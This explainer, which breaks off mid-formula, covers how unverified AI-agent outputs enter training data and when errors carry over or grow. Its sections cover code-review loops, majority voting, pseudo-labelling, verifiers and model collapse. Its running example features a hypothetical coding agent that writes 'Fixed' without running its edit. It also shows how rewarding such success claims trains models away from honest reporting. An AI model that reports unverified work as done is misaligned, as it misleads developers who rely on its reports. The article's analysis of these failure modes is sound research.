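# Training AI on Unverified Agent Outputs: When Errors Build Up and What Checking Must Supply

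## What are unverified agent outputs, and how do they become training data?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get their abilities from training on very large collections of text. Until the early 2020s, people had written almost all of that text. Models now write a growing share of it, and developers also deliberately collect models' work to train new ones. Much of this material has not passed any check. An *unverified output* is something an AI system produced that no person or automated check has shown to be correct. It may be right or wrong. Some researchers argue that training on such outputs passes mistakes from one model to the next and makes them worse.

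### A bug fix that nobody ran

Suppose an online shop shows the wrong delivery date for orders that fall at the end of February, and a developer gives the problem to a coding agent. An *agent* is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code runner. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents as language models joined to development tools that let them inspect a project's files, edit them, run tests and revise their changes. The shop's agent opens the file that computes dates, changes two lines, writes "Fixed: delivery dates are now correct", and stops without running the program, though it could have. The developer has other work and doesn't run it either. The shop's system stores the record of the agent's work.

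That record is called a *trajectory*, and it contains the agent's reasoning, its actions, and whatever the files and tools returned. If someone later collects it as training data, the model behind the agent becomes the *generator* of that data. A *verifier* decides whether to accept an output, and it can be a proof checker, a test suite, a person or another model. The February fix had no verifier. The agent's closing message does not count as one, because it comes from the same model that may have got the dates wrong.

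The developer did not test the new code on a range of February orders, so nobody knows whether the fix is correct. Correct dates would have shown that it works, at least for those orders, and wrong dates would have shown that it doesn't. The two changed lines already work or fail, and running them would change only what the developer knows. People tend to treat unknown correctness as if it were known. A company that trains on every stored trajectory treats unchecked outputs as right, while a critic who calls all unchecked data garbage treats them as wrong.

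The difference matters because a developer can train on a fix that is known to be right, and can discard a fix that is known to be wrong, repair it, or show it to a model as an example of what to avoid. Suppose a developer has 1,000 unverified fixes and 800 of them work. Most of the batch is good, but the developer doesn't know which 200 to remove.

### What training does with a wrong example

Models learn from examples in two main ways, by imitation and by reward, and a broken fix has a different effect in each.

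*Fine-tuning* is further training of an already capable model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples that each pair a prompt *x* (the bug report) with a target *y* (the stored fix). Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise log π(*y* | *x*), where π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model answers *x* with *y*. The earlier and much larger stage of training on general text follows the same rule, with the next piece of text as the target. Li, Sun and Deng (2026) point out in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* that this procedure has no signal beyond the dataset, since each example only makes its own target more probable. The formula does not measure correctness, so training raises the probability of a broken fix just as it does for a working one.

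When training examples disagree, a model that imitates them produces each version in proportion to how often it appears. If seventy of a hundred stored trajectories about the same February bug contain the same faulty edit, a model that fits them perfectly will produce that edit seven times in ten. It will also learn to close with "Fixed: delivery dates are now correct", because that message is part of the trajectory, even though in each of those cases nobody had run the edit.

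*Reinforcement learning* does not need a target. The model makes several attempts at a task, a verifier gives each attempt a reward *r*, and training compares that reward with a baseline *b*, often the average over the attempts. The difference, *A* = *r* − *b*, determines whether training makes an attempt more or less likely, and how strongly. For example, the model might try to fix the February bug four times, with a test suite giving 1 to a working fix and 0 to a broken one. If only the first attempt works, the average is 0.25, so *A* is +0.75 for the working fix and −0.25 for each broken one. Wrong examples are useful here because they show the model what to avoid.

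All of this depends on where the reward comes from. Suppose nobody runs the code, and the training system gives a reward of 1 to any attempt that ends with a report of success and 0 to the rest. If all four attempts end with "Fixed", every reward equals the average, so every push is zero and the model learns nothing about dates. It is worse if the three broken attempts end with "Fixed" and the working one ends with an honest note that the agent could not confirm the result. The average is then 0.75, so the working fix gets −0.75, each broken one gets +0.25, and training moves the model away from the only correct fix it found.

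Many developers use a method between these two that Li and colleagues call rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The model generates many answers, an acceptance test keeps some of them, and the model is then trained to imitate those. If the test rejects a broken fix, the fix is dropped, and training neither encourages nor discourages it. If the test accepts the broken fix, the model learns to imitate it like any other accepted answer.

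### The routes into training

The February fix can reach a later model by several paths, the most public of which is shared code. Developers store projects in repositories, record each change as a *commit*, and often propose changes through a *pull request*, which other people can examine before they merge it. Most open-source projects do this on GitHub. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) describe a loop in which developers put a model's code on GitHub, a company later gathers GitHub's contents as training text, and its new model learns from what older models wrote. Checks on pull requests interrupt this loop, since a change may have to compile, pass tests and satisfy a human reviewer. Song and colleagues argue that these checks are weakening because AI tools can produce changes faster than people can review them and AI systems do more of the reviewing. Some commits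 also reach a project's main version without any pull request.

In September 2026, agents wrote the first drafts of more than 40% of the pull requests on GitHub, up from 17% in March, for a total of 110 million that month. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports these figures from GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026), the company's annual report on its own platform, and notes that they do not measure software quality. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, adds that the count includes only the agents GitHub can detect, so it is a minimum, and that a first draft still has to be reviewed and merged.

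Other counts are lower, mostly because they measure different things. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked about 1,150 repositories and found that the average share of submitted pull requests with traceable AI use rose from 10.3% in the first quarter of 2026 to 16.8% in the second. Those second-quarter requests contained 22.5% of the submitted lines of code. They also made up 16.4% of *merged* requests, close to their share of submissions, so reviewers seem to have accepted them about as readily as other requests. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories for commits attributable to an AI system. In projects with at least one, such commits rose from 1.6% of activity in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026, excluding conventional bots.

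All of these counts are too low, by an unknown margin. Khosravani and Mockus found 28,154 Claude Code commits in data through late 2025 when they searched only for the agent's bot account, and 850,157 when they also searched for the signatures it leaves in commit messages. Users can turn these signatures off, which makes the agent's work hard to recognise. Horikawa and colleagues removed the signatures from 7.8 million commits and trained detectors to find the 5.9% that came from agents. Even with the best detector, about two of every three flagged commits carried no sign of an agent. A company could not reliably keep agent-written code out of its next training set by inspecting the code.

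None of these numbers is an error rate. Khosravani and Mockus found that developers later undid 1.1% of Claude Code's commits, compared with 1.6% of human commits in the same projects. For OpenHands, another coding agent, the rates were 1.38% for the agent and 1.03% for humans. These results are some evidence that agents' code isn't generally worse than people's, but only weak evidence that it is correct, because developers undo only the faults they notice. A mistake in the shop's February dates, for example, could go unnoticed until the following February.

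Ordinary web pages become training data in a similar way. In a Pew Research Center study, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 10,000 English-language pages collected in July 2026. The pages came from Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers have long used for training text. A detection tool found significant signs of AI writing or heavy AI editing in 10% of the pages, and in over a third of those published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In samples from earlier in 2026, the share was about 9% on .com addresses, 4.6% on .org, and around 1% on .edu and .gov. The tool makes mistakes in both directions. It also flagged about 1% of .com pages collected in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, which suggests that false alarms explain only a small part of the recent .com figure but could explain most of the .edu and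 .gov figures. As with code, a page written by AI may be accurate, and someone may have checked it.

A developer assembling a training set from such sources therefore doesn't know where the material came from or whether it is correct. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual situation as one where a developer has a collection of mixed and undocumented origin and must decide what to do with it before using any computing power on it. Better records of origin would help with that decision, but they would not show whether a given page or fix is correct, since people publish errors too.

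The fix can become training data even if it is never made public. Companies that run agents keep logs of what the agents did, and may train on them. According to a notice on the page of GitHub's *Agent-driven development in Copilot Applied Science*, from April 24, 2026 the company uses inputs, outputs, code snippets and their context from individual users of Copilot, its coding assistant, to train its models, unless the user opts out. Logs contain hints about quality, such as whether a user kept a suggested change. But a user can keep a change without running it, as the shop's developer did with the February fix.

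Developers also have models produce training data on purpose. Li and colleagues call supervision *synthetic* if an automated process made it, not because it is fake. The term covers written answers as well as preferences, rewards, feedback from verifiers, and trajectories that a developer decided to keep. They say synthetic data is spreading because high-quality human text may be running short and because long, multi-step tasks need feedback that ordinary text does not contain. Synthetic data can be thoroughly checked or not checked at all. A developer might have an agent repair ten thousand bugs and keep only the trajectories whose code passed a good test suite, or keep every trajectory that ended with "Fixed".

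In the remaining route, which researchers call *distillation*, a weaker model learns to imitate answers or trajectories written by a stronger one. This differs from *self-training*, in which a model learns from outputs that it or an earlier version of it produced. A stronger teacher can improve a weaker student, and Li and colleagues count a fixed teacher as an outside source of information. But the teacher's individual answers may still be unverified. If the stronger model wrote the broken February fix, the student will learn it along with the teacher's correct answers.

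### Two claims in one

People who argue against training on all this material make two claims, which they do not always distinguish. They claim that unchecked data pass on errors and that those errors grow.

Let *e*₀ be the share of tasks that the generator gets wrong, *e*₁ the share that a model gets wrong after training on the generator's unchecked outputs, and *c* the share that the same model would get wrong if it had trained on correct answers to the same tasks instead. Errors have passed from the generator to the model if *e*₁ is greater than *c*. They have grown if *e*₁ is greater than *e*₀, and they keep growing if each further round of training raises the share again.

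Suppose the generator fails on 20% of bug reports, and a second model trained on its unchecked fixes fails on 18%. If all the fixes had been correct, the second model would have failed on 12%. The incorrect fixes therefore raised its failure rate by six percentage points. It still fails less often than the generator, so errors were passed on but did not grow. These numbers are invented, but the training method does not rule out such a result.

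Song and colleagues show that training on a model's own unfiltered samples only teaches the next model to imitate the current one, whether or not the code is correct or even runs. Perfect imitation would therefore keep the error rate the same in every round. Li and colleagues reach a compatible result from the data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory that processing data cannot add information about its source. Without an outside signal, a training loop can therefore at best preserve the information about the task that it started with. In practice, they argue, limited samples and imperfect training usually lose some of that information. Repeated loss of this kind is one explanation for *model collapse*, the decline in accuracy or variety of models repeatedly trained on model-made data. However, the theorem limits only information, so a model can still answer more questions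 correctly by making better use of the information it already has.

A model's errors can also increase without being copied from its training data. For example, a generator might produce a thousand working fixes, all for common bugs. A model trained only on those fixes could become worse at fixing rare bugs.

The two claims need different experiments. One round of training can show whether errors carry over, provided the researchers also train a comparison model on correct answers. To learn whether errors keep growing, they have to repeat the cycle. Myakala and colleagues ran a small single-round test, fine-tuning on collections that contained AI-written text, and found no loss of accuracy that they could attribute to that text. This result counts against the view that AI-written text always does damage, but it doesn't show what would happen after several rounds or with a collection in which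 many of the fixes were broken.

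## Do errors in unchecked outputs cancel out, or does the model learn them?

Both can happen. The result depends on how a generator spreads its errors over different questions, as well as on how many errors it makes. The usual argument against training on unchecked outputs leaves this out. It has four premises:

1. The generator gets some of its tasks wrong.
2. Nothing in the stored outputs marks the wrong ones.
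3. Training makes every stored output more likely, right or wrong.
4. The new model learns about the tasks only through those outputs.

The conclusion is that the new model will be wrong at least as often as the generator.

Generators make mistakes, and imitation raises the probability of whatever the dataset contains, including those mistakes. But there may be signs of which outputs are wrong, even if no one has checked them. If a generator answers the same question a hundred times and gives one answer eighty times, that frequency is some evidence that the answer is right, and a learner can use it without any outside checking, though the most common answer is sometimes wrong.

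### Ten kinds of question

Suppose there are ten kinds of question, each with one right answer and one tempting wrong answer. Generator A is right 80% of the time on every kind. A learner collects many of Generator A's answers and adopts the most common one for each kind. The learner will then score 100%, even though Generator A scored 80%.

Generator B is right 70% of the time on five kinds and 45% of the time on the other five, or 57.5% overall. The same learner now gets five kinds right and five wrong, so it scores 50%, which is worse than the generator. More data only increases its confidence in the five wrong answers. The table shows the learner's expected accuracy as the number of examples grows.

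| Examples of each kind | Accuracy where B is right 70% of the time | Accuracy where B is right 45% of the time | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 45% | 57.5% |
| 11 | 92% | 37% | 64% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 16% | 58% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | 50% |

With eleven examples of each kind, the learner beats the generator because it improves on the easier kinds faster than it gets worse on the harder ones. A developer who stopped at eleven would conclude that unchecked data was safe.

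A learner that copies the full spread of a generator's answers, instead of picking the most common one, keeps the generator's error rate. It scores 80% after training on Generator A and 57.5% after training on Generator B.

The right answer can win the vote even when the generator gives it less than half the time. If Generator B's wrong answers to the harder kinds of question had been spread across a dozen different mistakes, each rare, the right answer would still have been the most common at 45%, and the learner would have scored 100%. The learner goes wrong because of *systematic errors*, mistakes that the generator makes most of the time on a given kind of question. For example, a coding agent that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year will get 2100 wrong in every calendar program it writes, whereas one that mistypes a number in one fix out of ten makes only occasional slips.

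*No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) describes the same problem in datasets that software extracts from scientific articles. When the software misreads a single number, correct values from other articles that report the same quantity outnumber the wrong one. When it misreads a unit convention in the same way in every article that uses it, the wrong values can outnumber the right ones. No purely statistical method can then distinguish them, so finding the error takes knowledge of the physics or a record of where each value came from.

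### Whether trained models copy or vote

Real language models fall somewhere between the copying learner and the voting learner, partly because of *temperature*, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most likely options when it writes. At temperature 1, the model produces each option with its learned probability. At temperature 0.5, the system squares each probability and rescales the results. If a one-word answer has two options, a right answer with 80% probability then appears 94% of the time, and one with 45% probability appears 40% of the time. Near temperature 0, the model almost always gives its most likely answer.

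*Transcendence* (2024) proves that a model can outperform every source it learned from by sampling at low temperature, provided that always choosing the most likely answer would beat the best single source. Copying the sources' full distribution cannot achieve this. The paper interprets low-temperature sampling as a majority vote among the sources. The condition fails where most sources make the same mistake.

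Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, compared scattered errors with consistent ones. Krestnikov trained small language models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one dataset, the wrong solutions contained random errors. In another, all the wrong solutions to each type of problem followed a single false rule. Krestnikov measured the probability a model gave the correct solution as a share of the total probability it gave that solution and every wrong one the error-generating program could have produced. A model that simply copied its training data would score 50%.

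At 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the correct solution held 59.0% against random errors and 48.8% against the consistent false rule. The gap was wider when the models wrote out their most likely solutions to new problems. Those trained with random errors got 52.8% right, and those trained with the false rule got 35.5% right. A vote would produce this pattern, since random errors split the probability of a wrong answer among many alternatives.

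The share of wrong examples mattered too. When the training data contained four different random errors for every correct solution, the models still preferred the correct one 36.1% of the time, although it made up only 20% of the examples. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, the models preferred the false solution more often than its share of the examples would suggest. They chose it in 72% of pairs when it supplied 60% of the examples, and in 90% when it supplied 80%.

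Errors can fail to cancel out even when they differ from problem to problem. In a further test, the wrong answers followed a pattern that the model could learn from one digit in the question. The correct answer's share fell to between 43% and 45% in models of up to three billion parameters. It was still more probable than the wrong answer that fit the pattern, so the models had not simply adopted the pattern.

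These models are far smaller than commercial ones, and their preference for correct solutions was modest. In the main collection, it did not appear in models below 86 million parameters. Models did favor correct solutions over one false rule, which corrupted only the first step of a calculation, and Krestnikov cannot explain why. He also withdrew an earlier explanation, that models prefer whichever set of answers has the shorter description, after control experiments failed to support it. The contrast between random errors and a consistent rule still appeared in those experiments.

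### Why a model repeats its own mistakes

Voting among outputs works best when their errors are independent, but training sets often contain many outputs from one model, all produced by the same parameters. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) lists several sources of error that would affect every attempt at a question. Some problems are too hard to compute. Other prompts differ from anything in the training data, such as the question of whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, which resembles a more familiar question with a different answer. Models also reproduce falsehoods in their training text.

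Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how often models repeat the same wrong answer. They asked models trivia and science questions, and whenever a model's main answer was wrong, they drew fifteen more. They counted the error as self-consistent if all fifteen meant the same as the wrong answer. They tested nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. As models grew, self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or became slightly more so, while other errors became much rarer. If newer models follow the same pattern, a vote among a model's own answers will confirm a growing share of its errors.

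Step-by-step reasoning has a similar effect. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without writing out their reasoning first, so the parameters were the same in both conditions. Each model answered every problem eight times. Althoubi calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match:

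C = Σ *nₐ*(*nₐ* − 1) / *n*(*n* − 1)

Here *n* is the number of wrong answers to the problem and *nₐ* is the number that give the wrong answer *a*. If a model gives six wrong answers, four identical and two unique, C is (4 × 3)/(6 × 5), or 0.4.

Reasoning raised the average in all ten comparisons, across two model sizes and five benchmarks. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the smaller model's average rose from 0.379 to 0.509. Reasoning also cut the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right, from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. Outputs from a reasoning model therefore contain fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones are harder to correct by majority vote.

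Different models often make different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that a larger Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where a Qwen model made self-consistent errors. In a dataset that pools outputs from several unrelated models, the other models' answers could therefore outnumber some of each model's systematic errors. However, the finding comes from only one pair of models, and pooling doesn't protect against a misconception that the models all learned from the same web pages.

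### Earlier evidence from pseudo-labels

Researchers studied self-training long before language models could write code. Labelled photographs are expensive because a person has to say what each one shows, while unlabelled photographs are almost free. In *pseudo-labelling*, a classifier learns from a few labelled examples, guesses labels for the rest, and then trains on its guesses, which are a simple form of unverified output.

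A related method fits a statistical model to labelled and unlabelled examples together. Cozman (2003), in *Semi-Supervised Learning of Mixture Models*, showed that adding unlabelled data can increase a classifier's errors even where adding labelled data would reduce them. The mathematical analysis attributes this to bias, which is systematic rather than random error. It can happen when the classifier's assumptions don't match the process that produced the data.

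Suppose a program sorts a shop's messages into orders and complaints, assuming that each type forms one cluster. But orders form two clusters, large and small, and complaints look much like small orders. Forty labelled messages give a rough but usable boundary. When 100,000 unlabelled messages are added, the best two-cluster fit puts large orders in one cluster and everything else in the other, and adding more messages only makes this wrong boundary more precise.

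*Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) uses *confirmation bias* to mean that a neural network trains on its own wrong guesses, becomes more confident in them, and then resists correction. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, plain pseudo-labelling with 500 true labels had an error rate of 52.4%, compared with 43.6% for training on the labels alone. With 4,000 true labels, pseudo-labelling did better, at 11.4% compared with 19.3%. The comparison is rough because the paired figures come from different held-out images and slightly different settings, but pseudo-labelling seems to have reduced accuracy when the starting classifier was poor and improved it when the classifier was better.

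With 500 labels, two changes together cut the error to 13.7%, while either alone left it above 30%. One was *mixup*, which trains the network on blends of two images and their labels to keep it from becoming too certain. The other was to put at least 16 truly labelled images in every batch of 100, where chance would have supplied about one. Neither change adds information about the images, since the network already had the true labels, but the second keeps those labels from having too little influence among tens of thousands of guesses.

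There is also a proof that self-training can correct errors, under stated conditions. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, call two inputs neighbours if small changes, such as a slight shift of an image, can make them overlap. Their theorem has three main requirements:

- The old classifier mislabels less than a third of every class.
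- Any sufficiently small group of inputs from one class has a neighbourhood more than three times its own size within that class. They call this *expansion*.
- Neighbours rarely belong to different classes.

Training must also push the new classifier to give neighbouring inputs the same label. The new error rate then satisfies

new error ≤ 2/(*c* − 1) × old error + 2*c*/(*c* − 1) × μ

where μ bounds the share of inputs that lie too close to another class. The number *c* is the smaller of two quantities, the expansion factor and 1 divided by the worst class's error rate. If the worst class has 10% wrong labels and the expansion factor is 5, then *c* is 5. An old error rate of 8% falls to at most 4%, plus 2.5μ. As *c* approaches 3, the multiplier on the old error approaches 1 and the guarantee of improvement disappears.

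Neighbouring images correct the errors. Expansion ensures that any patch of mislabelled images borders a larger region of correctly labelled ones, and training for consistency spreads the correct label inward. The conditions exclude a large, isolated block of mistakes. For example, if a classifier labels every dog photographed on snow as a wolf, and those photographs resemble only one another, they have no correctly labelled neighbours to correct them. *Self-Training* (2022), a survey of the field, describes a later guarantee for simpler, linear classifiers. That guarantee also depends on a good enough starting point. All these proofs concern choosing among fixed labels. When the task is to fix a bug, it is much harder to say which bug reports are neighbours, or whether neighbours share a correct fix.

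### What the new model can know

The argument's last premise, that the new model learns about the tasks only through the old model's outputs, is what allows the data processing inequality to apply to self-training. Let *X* be the truth about the tasks, *D* the training data and *Z* the trained model. The *mutual information* I(*X*; *Z*) measures, in bits, how much knowing *Z* reduces uncertainty about *X*. If everything *Z* holds about *X* came through *D*, then

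I(*X*; *Z*) = I(*X*; *D*) − I(*X*; *D* | *Z*) ≤ I(*X*; *D*)

The subtracted term is the information about the truth that was in the data *D* but that the model didn't learn in training, and it can't be negative. In self-training, the old model generates *D*, so Li and colleagues conclude that the loop can at best preserve the information the old model had.

Accuracy can still rise under this limit, as it did for the learner that went from 80% to 100%. On yes-or-no questions whose two answers are equally likely, a model that is right 80% of the time and one that is right 20% of the time both supply about 0.28 bits per answer, because someone who knew the second model's record could reverse its answers. Generator A already gave the right answer the highest probability on every kind of question, so the vote recovered it even though individual answers could be wrong.

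Someone who knew that Generator B's narrow majorities were wrong could also have worked out the correct answers from its outputs. But the outputs don't show that these majorities are wrong, so a learner without this outside knowledge has no reason to overturn a majority of 55%.

The premise often fails, partly because new questions carry information. If a developer gives an old model 10,000 fresh bug reports from customers, the reports describe real faults in real software, whatever the model writes about them. The new model learns from the reports as well as the fixes. The theorem by Wei and colleagues relies on this kind of information, because the arrangement of the unlabelled photographs shows which ones belong together. If the old model also invents the questions, the new model loses this source of information.

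Tools and environments return facts too. If an agent runs its February fix and gets back a wrong delivery date, its trajectory now includes a fact about the code that no model made up, even if nobody has checked the result. But that fact doesn't correct the rest of the trajectory, which may still end with the agent writing "Fixed".

Computation is a more contested exception. Mutual information doesn't account for how much computation it takes to extract a fact. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue that this makes it a poor guide to what real learners gain from data. Mathematicians derive new results from axioms without any outside information. AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, became stronger than any human using only the rules and games against itself. By the classical measures, both learned almost nothing. Finzi and colleagues propose *epiplexity*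 as a measure of the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data, and they show that computation can increase it. *Verification with Transfer* (2026) similarly distinguishes information that reaches a learner from information that the learner can use.

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, agree that computation can give better access to existing information, but they treat the inequality as a limit that no amount of computation can raise. They add that if a model trained to copy its predecessor ends up different from it, nothing in the procedure makes the difference an improvement. They argue that a system needs some way of finding out that it is wrong in order to improve.

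The two positions are compatible because they apply to different types of question. The product of two ten-digit numbers follows from the numbers, so a model that works it out slowly can write useful training data for one that answers at once. But a model can't compute whether the shop's courier delivers on Sundays, so if the old model has this wrong, more thinking won't correct it. Code is in between, because its behaviour follows from the program but its purpose depends on what the shop wanted. AlphaZero is weak support for training on unchecked outputs, since the rules of the game decide who won and so act as a verifier.

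### What a verdict adds

A verifier breaks the closed chain. Let *S* be its verdict. Li and colleagues show that the limit then becomes

I(*X*; *Z*) ≤ I(*X*; *D*) + I(*X*; *S* | *D*)

where the added term is what the verdict reveals about the truth beyond what the data already held. A pass or fail verdict has only two values, so it can add at most one bit. It comes closest to that when the outcome is hardest to predict. If a generator is right 45% of the time, learning whether one of its answers passed is worth up to 0.99 bits. At 80% the limit is 0.72 bits, and at 99% it is 0.08.

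A small amount of verification can have a large effect. With generator B, the voting learner got five of the ten kinds of question wrong. Suppose a reliable verifier checks only the most common answer to each kind. Five answers pass and five fail. Each question has only two candidate answers, so a failure shows that the other is right, and the ten verdicts raise the learner's accuracy from 50% to 100%. With a thousand candidates, a failure would rule out only one. A pass would still identify the right answer, so it helps if the generator is right at least some of the time.

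The verdict has to come from outside the old model, because the added term is zero if that model computes the verdict from what it already contains. Li and colleagues trained a judge model on its own earlier judgements, without an outside reference. The judge had to infer the standards for a good answer from the conversation and then apply them. After each round of training it accepted fewer answers, until it rejected nearly all of them, although the answers themselves had not changed.

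Verdicts can also contain random or systematic errors. Li and colleagues had another judge score 1,000 answers sixteen times each against lists of requirements. All sixteen scorings agreed on every requirement for only 24% of the answers. Reinforcement learning with this judge still worked, and the resulting model did well on new kinds of task. They argue that random disagreements cancel out over many training steps, while a consistent bias adds up.

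A verifier also doesn't need to reveal the right answer. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, prove this for the simple case of linear regression, where a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of its inputs. A generator estimates the weights from real data, with slight errors, and then produces new training examples by adding random noise of typical size σ to its own predictions. A verifier that knows the correct value accepts an example if it lies within δ of that value, and reveals nothing else.

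When the noise is large compared with both δ and the generator's own error, and enough examples pass the verifier, retraining all the weights on the accepted examples reduces the inherited error. The leading term of that error is proportional to (δ/σ)⁴, so halving δ cuts the term about sixteenfold. The error shrinks because the noise sometimes produces values better than the generator's own predictions, and the verifier accepts them. But too much noise leaves few accepted examples to train on.

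The gain can be small when the generator's error is large compared with the noise. Its proposals then stay close to its own predictions, and the verifier mostly accepts examples that the generator already had nearly right. A coding agent with a systematic error has the same problem. If it makes the same leap-year mistake in a thousand attempts at a fix, a perfect test suite will reject them all. That leaves no examples to imitate, and the rewards in reinforcement learning don't distinguish between attempts.

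## What happens when unchecked outputs feed one round of learning after another?

If every model copied its predecessor perfectly, the error rate would never change, so errors grow only when something besides copying happens. Each round learns from a limited sample, which chance distorts, and rare cases drop out altogether. Developers often generate training data with settings that favour likely outputs. New work may also build on earlier mistakes, so that one wrong result produces several more.

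### Small chance errors, repeated

Suppose the online shop's delivery times follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of five days and a variance of 1 (a standard deviation of one day). A model sees *n* delivery times and fits a bell curve by *maximum likelihood*, which means choosing the curve that makes those times most probable. Its mean *m* and variance *v* are

*m* = Σ *xᵢ* / *n*

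*v* = Σ (*xᵢ* − *m*)² / *n*

The model generates *n* new delivery times from its curve, the next model fits a curve to those, and so on. No real delivery times are added after the first round.

On average *v* comes out too small, because *m* comes from the same times and lies closer to them than the true mean does. The expected shortfall is 1/*n* of the variance, and every round takes that share again from what is left. After *t* rounds,

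expected variance = original variance × (1 − 1/*n*)^*t*

With 100 delivery times per round, 100 rounds leave 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

The mean drifts too. Each fitted mean is slightly off, and the next round starts from that error. After *t* rounds, the expected squared distance from the true mean is the original variance × (1 − (1 − 1/*n*)^*t*), which equals the variance the curve has lost. After 100 rounds, the model's centre is typically about 0.8 days off. The shop would give customers narrower delivery estimates centred on the wrong time, even though each model fitted its data correctly.

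The 37% is an average across runs, pulled up by a few that keep much more of their variance. In a typical run, only about 13% of the original variance remains. Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* keeps the average from shrinking, but a typical run still ends with about 36%. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues prove in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that even with this correction, the variance goes to zero with probability 1 if the rounds continue forever with a fixed sample size.

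Increasing the sample size each round can prevent this, but how fast it must grow depends on the kind of error. In simple cases with only random error, the sample size in round *t* only needs to grow slightly faster than *t*. In an example from *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025), every fit has a small bias as well as noise, and the sample size must grow faster than *t*².

### How slips become systematic errors

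Suppose one bug report in a hundred concerns leap years, and a model learns from 100 reports. The chance that none of them concerns leap years is again 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. If none does, a model that only copies its training data will never produce a leap-year report, and neither will later models trained on its outputs. Shumailov and colleagues follow this process until only one kind of output remains. Each kind's chance of being the one that remains equals its share of the original data.

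That result means repeated copying can turn occasional mistakes into systematic ones without changing the average error rate. Suppose a copying learner answers each of many questions correctly 80% of the time and gives a single wrong answer the other 20%. After enough rounds, it gives only one answer to each question, and that answer is right for about 80% of the questions. A majority vote among the model's answers would have corrected the mistakes at the start, but it no longer can, because the model now gives the same wrong answer every time.

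### Favouring likely outputs

Low-temperature sampling changes the error rate. Take Generator B from the earlier example, with its five easier and five harder kinds of question. Suppose each new model copies its training data exactly, from so many examples that chance has no effect, and then generates the next dataset at temperature 0.5.

| Round | Right on the easier kinds | Right on the harder kinds | Overall |
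|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70% | 45% | 57.5% |
| 1 | 84% | 40% | 62% |
| 2 | 97% | 31% | 64% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 17% | 58% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 0.2% | 50% |

Accuracy rises for two rounds and then falls below where it began. As with the voting learner, stopping early would hide the damage.

Errors also grow when outputs depend on one another. If the shop's refund program takes its dates from the faulty February fix, it can issue wrong refunds even if its own code is perfect. Suppose each new program has a 95% chance of being sound but works only if the program beneath it works. A stack of ten programs then has about a 60% chance of working. This is the worst case, since building on a faulty program sometimes exposes the fault.

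### The 2024 experiment

Shumailov and colleagues made *model collapse* widely known with an experiment published in *Nature*. They fine-tuned a small language model, OPT-125m, on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. For every passage of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), the tuned model wrote the next 64. These continuations formed a new dataset of the same size, and they trained the next generation on it. They continued for nine generations and repeated the experiment five times.

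The researchers measured *perplexity* on real Wikipedia text. A perplexity of 34 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real text lowered perplexity from 115 to 34, but generations trained on model-made text lost 20 to 28 points of that gain. The loss was minor when the researchers mixed a random 10% of the original data into each round and trained for longer. The decline is more obvious in the generated text than in the perplexity scores. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails.

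The experiment doesn't isolate sampling error, because the models generated their text with *beam search*. This method keeps several promising continuations at each step, here five, and picks the one with the highest overall probability, so it favours likely outputs much as a low temperature does. With a penalty on repeated phrases, the next models did even worse.

Perplexity also measures how well a model fits the original text, not whether its statements are true. Even the model trained on real Wikipedia text described an 18th-century church as dating from the late 19th century. Nobody counted the false statements in each generation, so the experiment is evidence that models drift from their original data, but only indirect evidence that they become wrong more often.

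### Keeping the old data

In the harsher version of that experiment, each generation's text replaced everything before it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the data with adding to them. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and each model wrote a new collection of the same size. When the new stories replaced the old ones in the training data, the loss on held-out stories from the original collection rose with every round, and faster at a sampling temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0. When the researchers added the new stories to the old ones, the loss stayed level or fell.

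They also prove a bound for linear regression with *d* inputs. Each round adds *T* examples whose labels contain random noise of variance σ². The expected error after *n* rounds, measured as squared distance from the original weights, is

replacing: σ²*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1) × *n*

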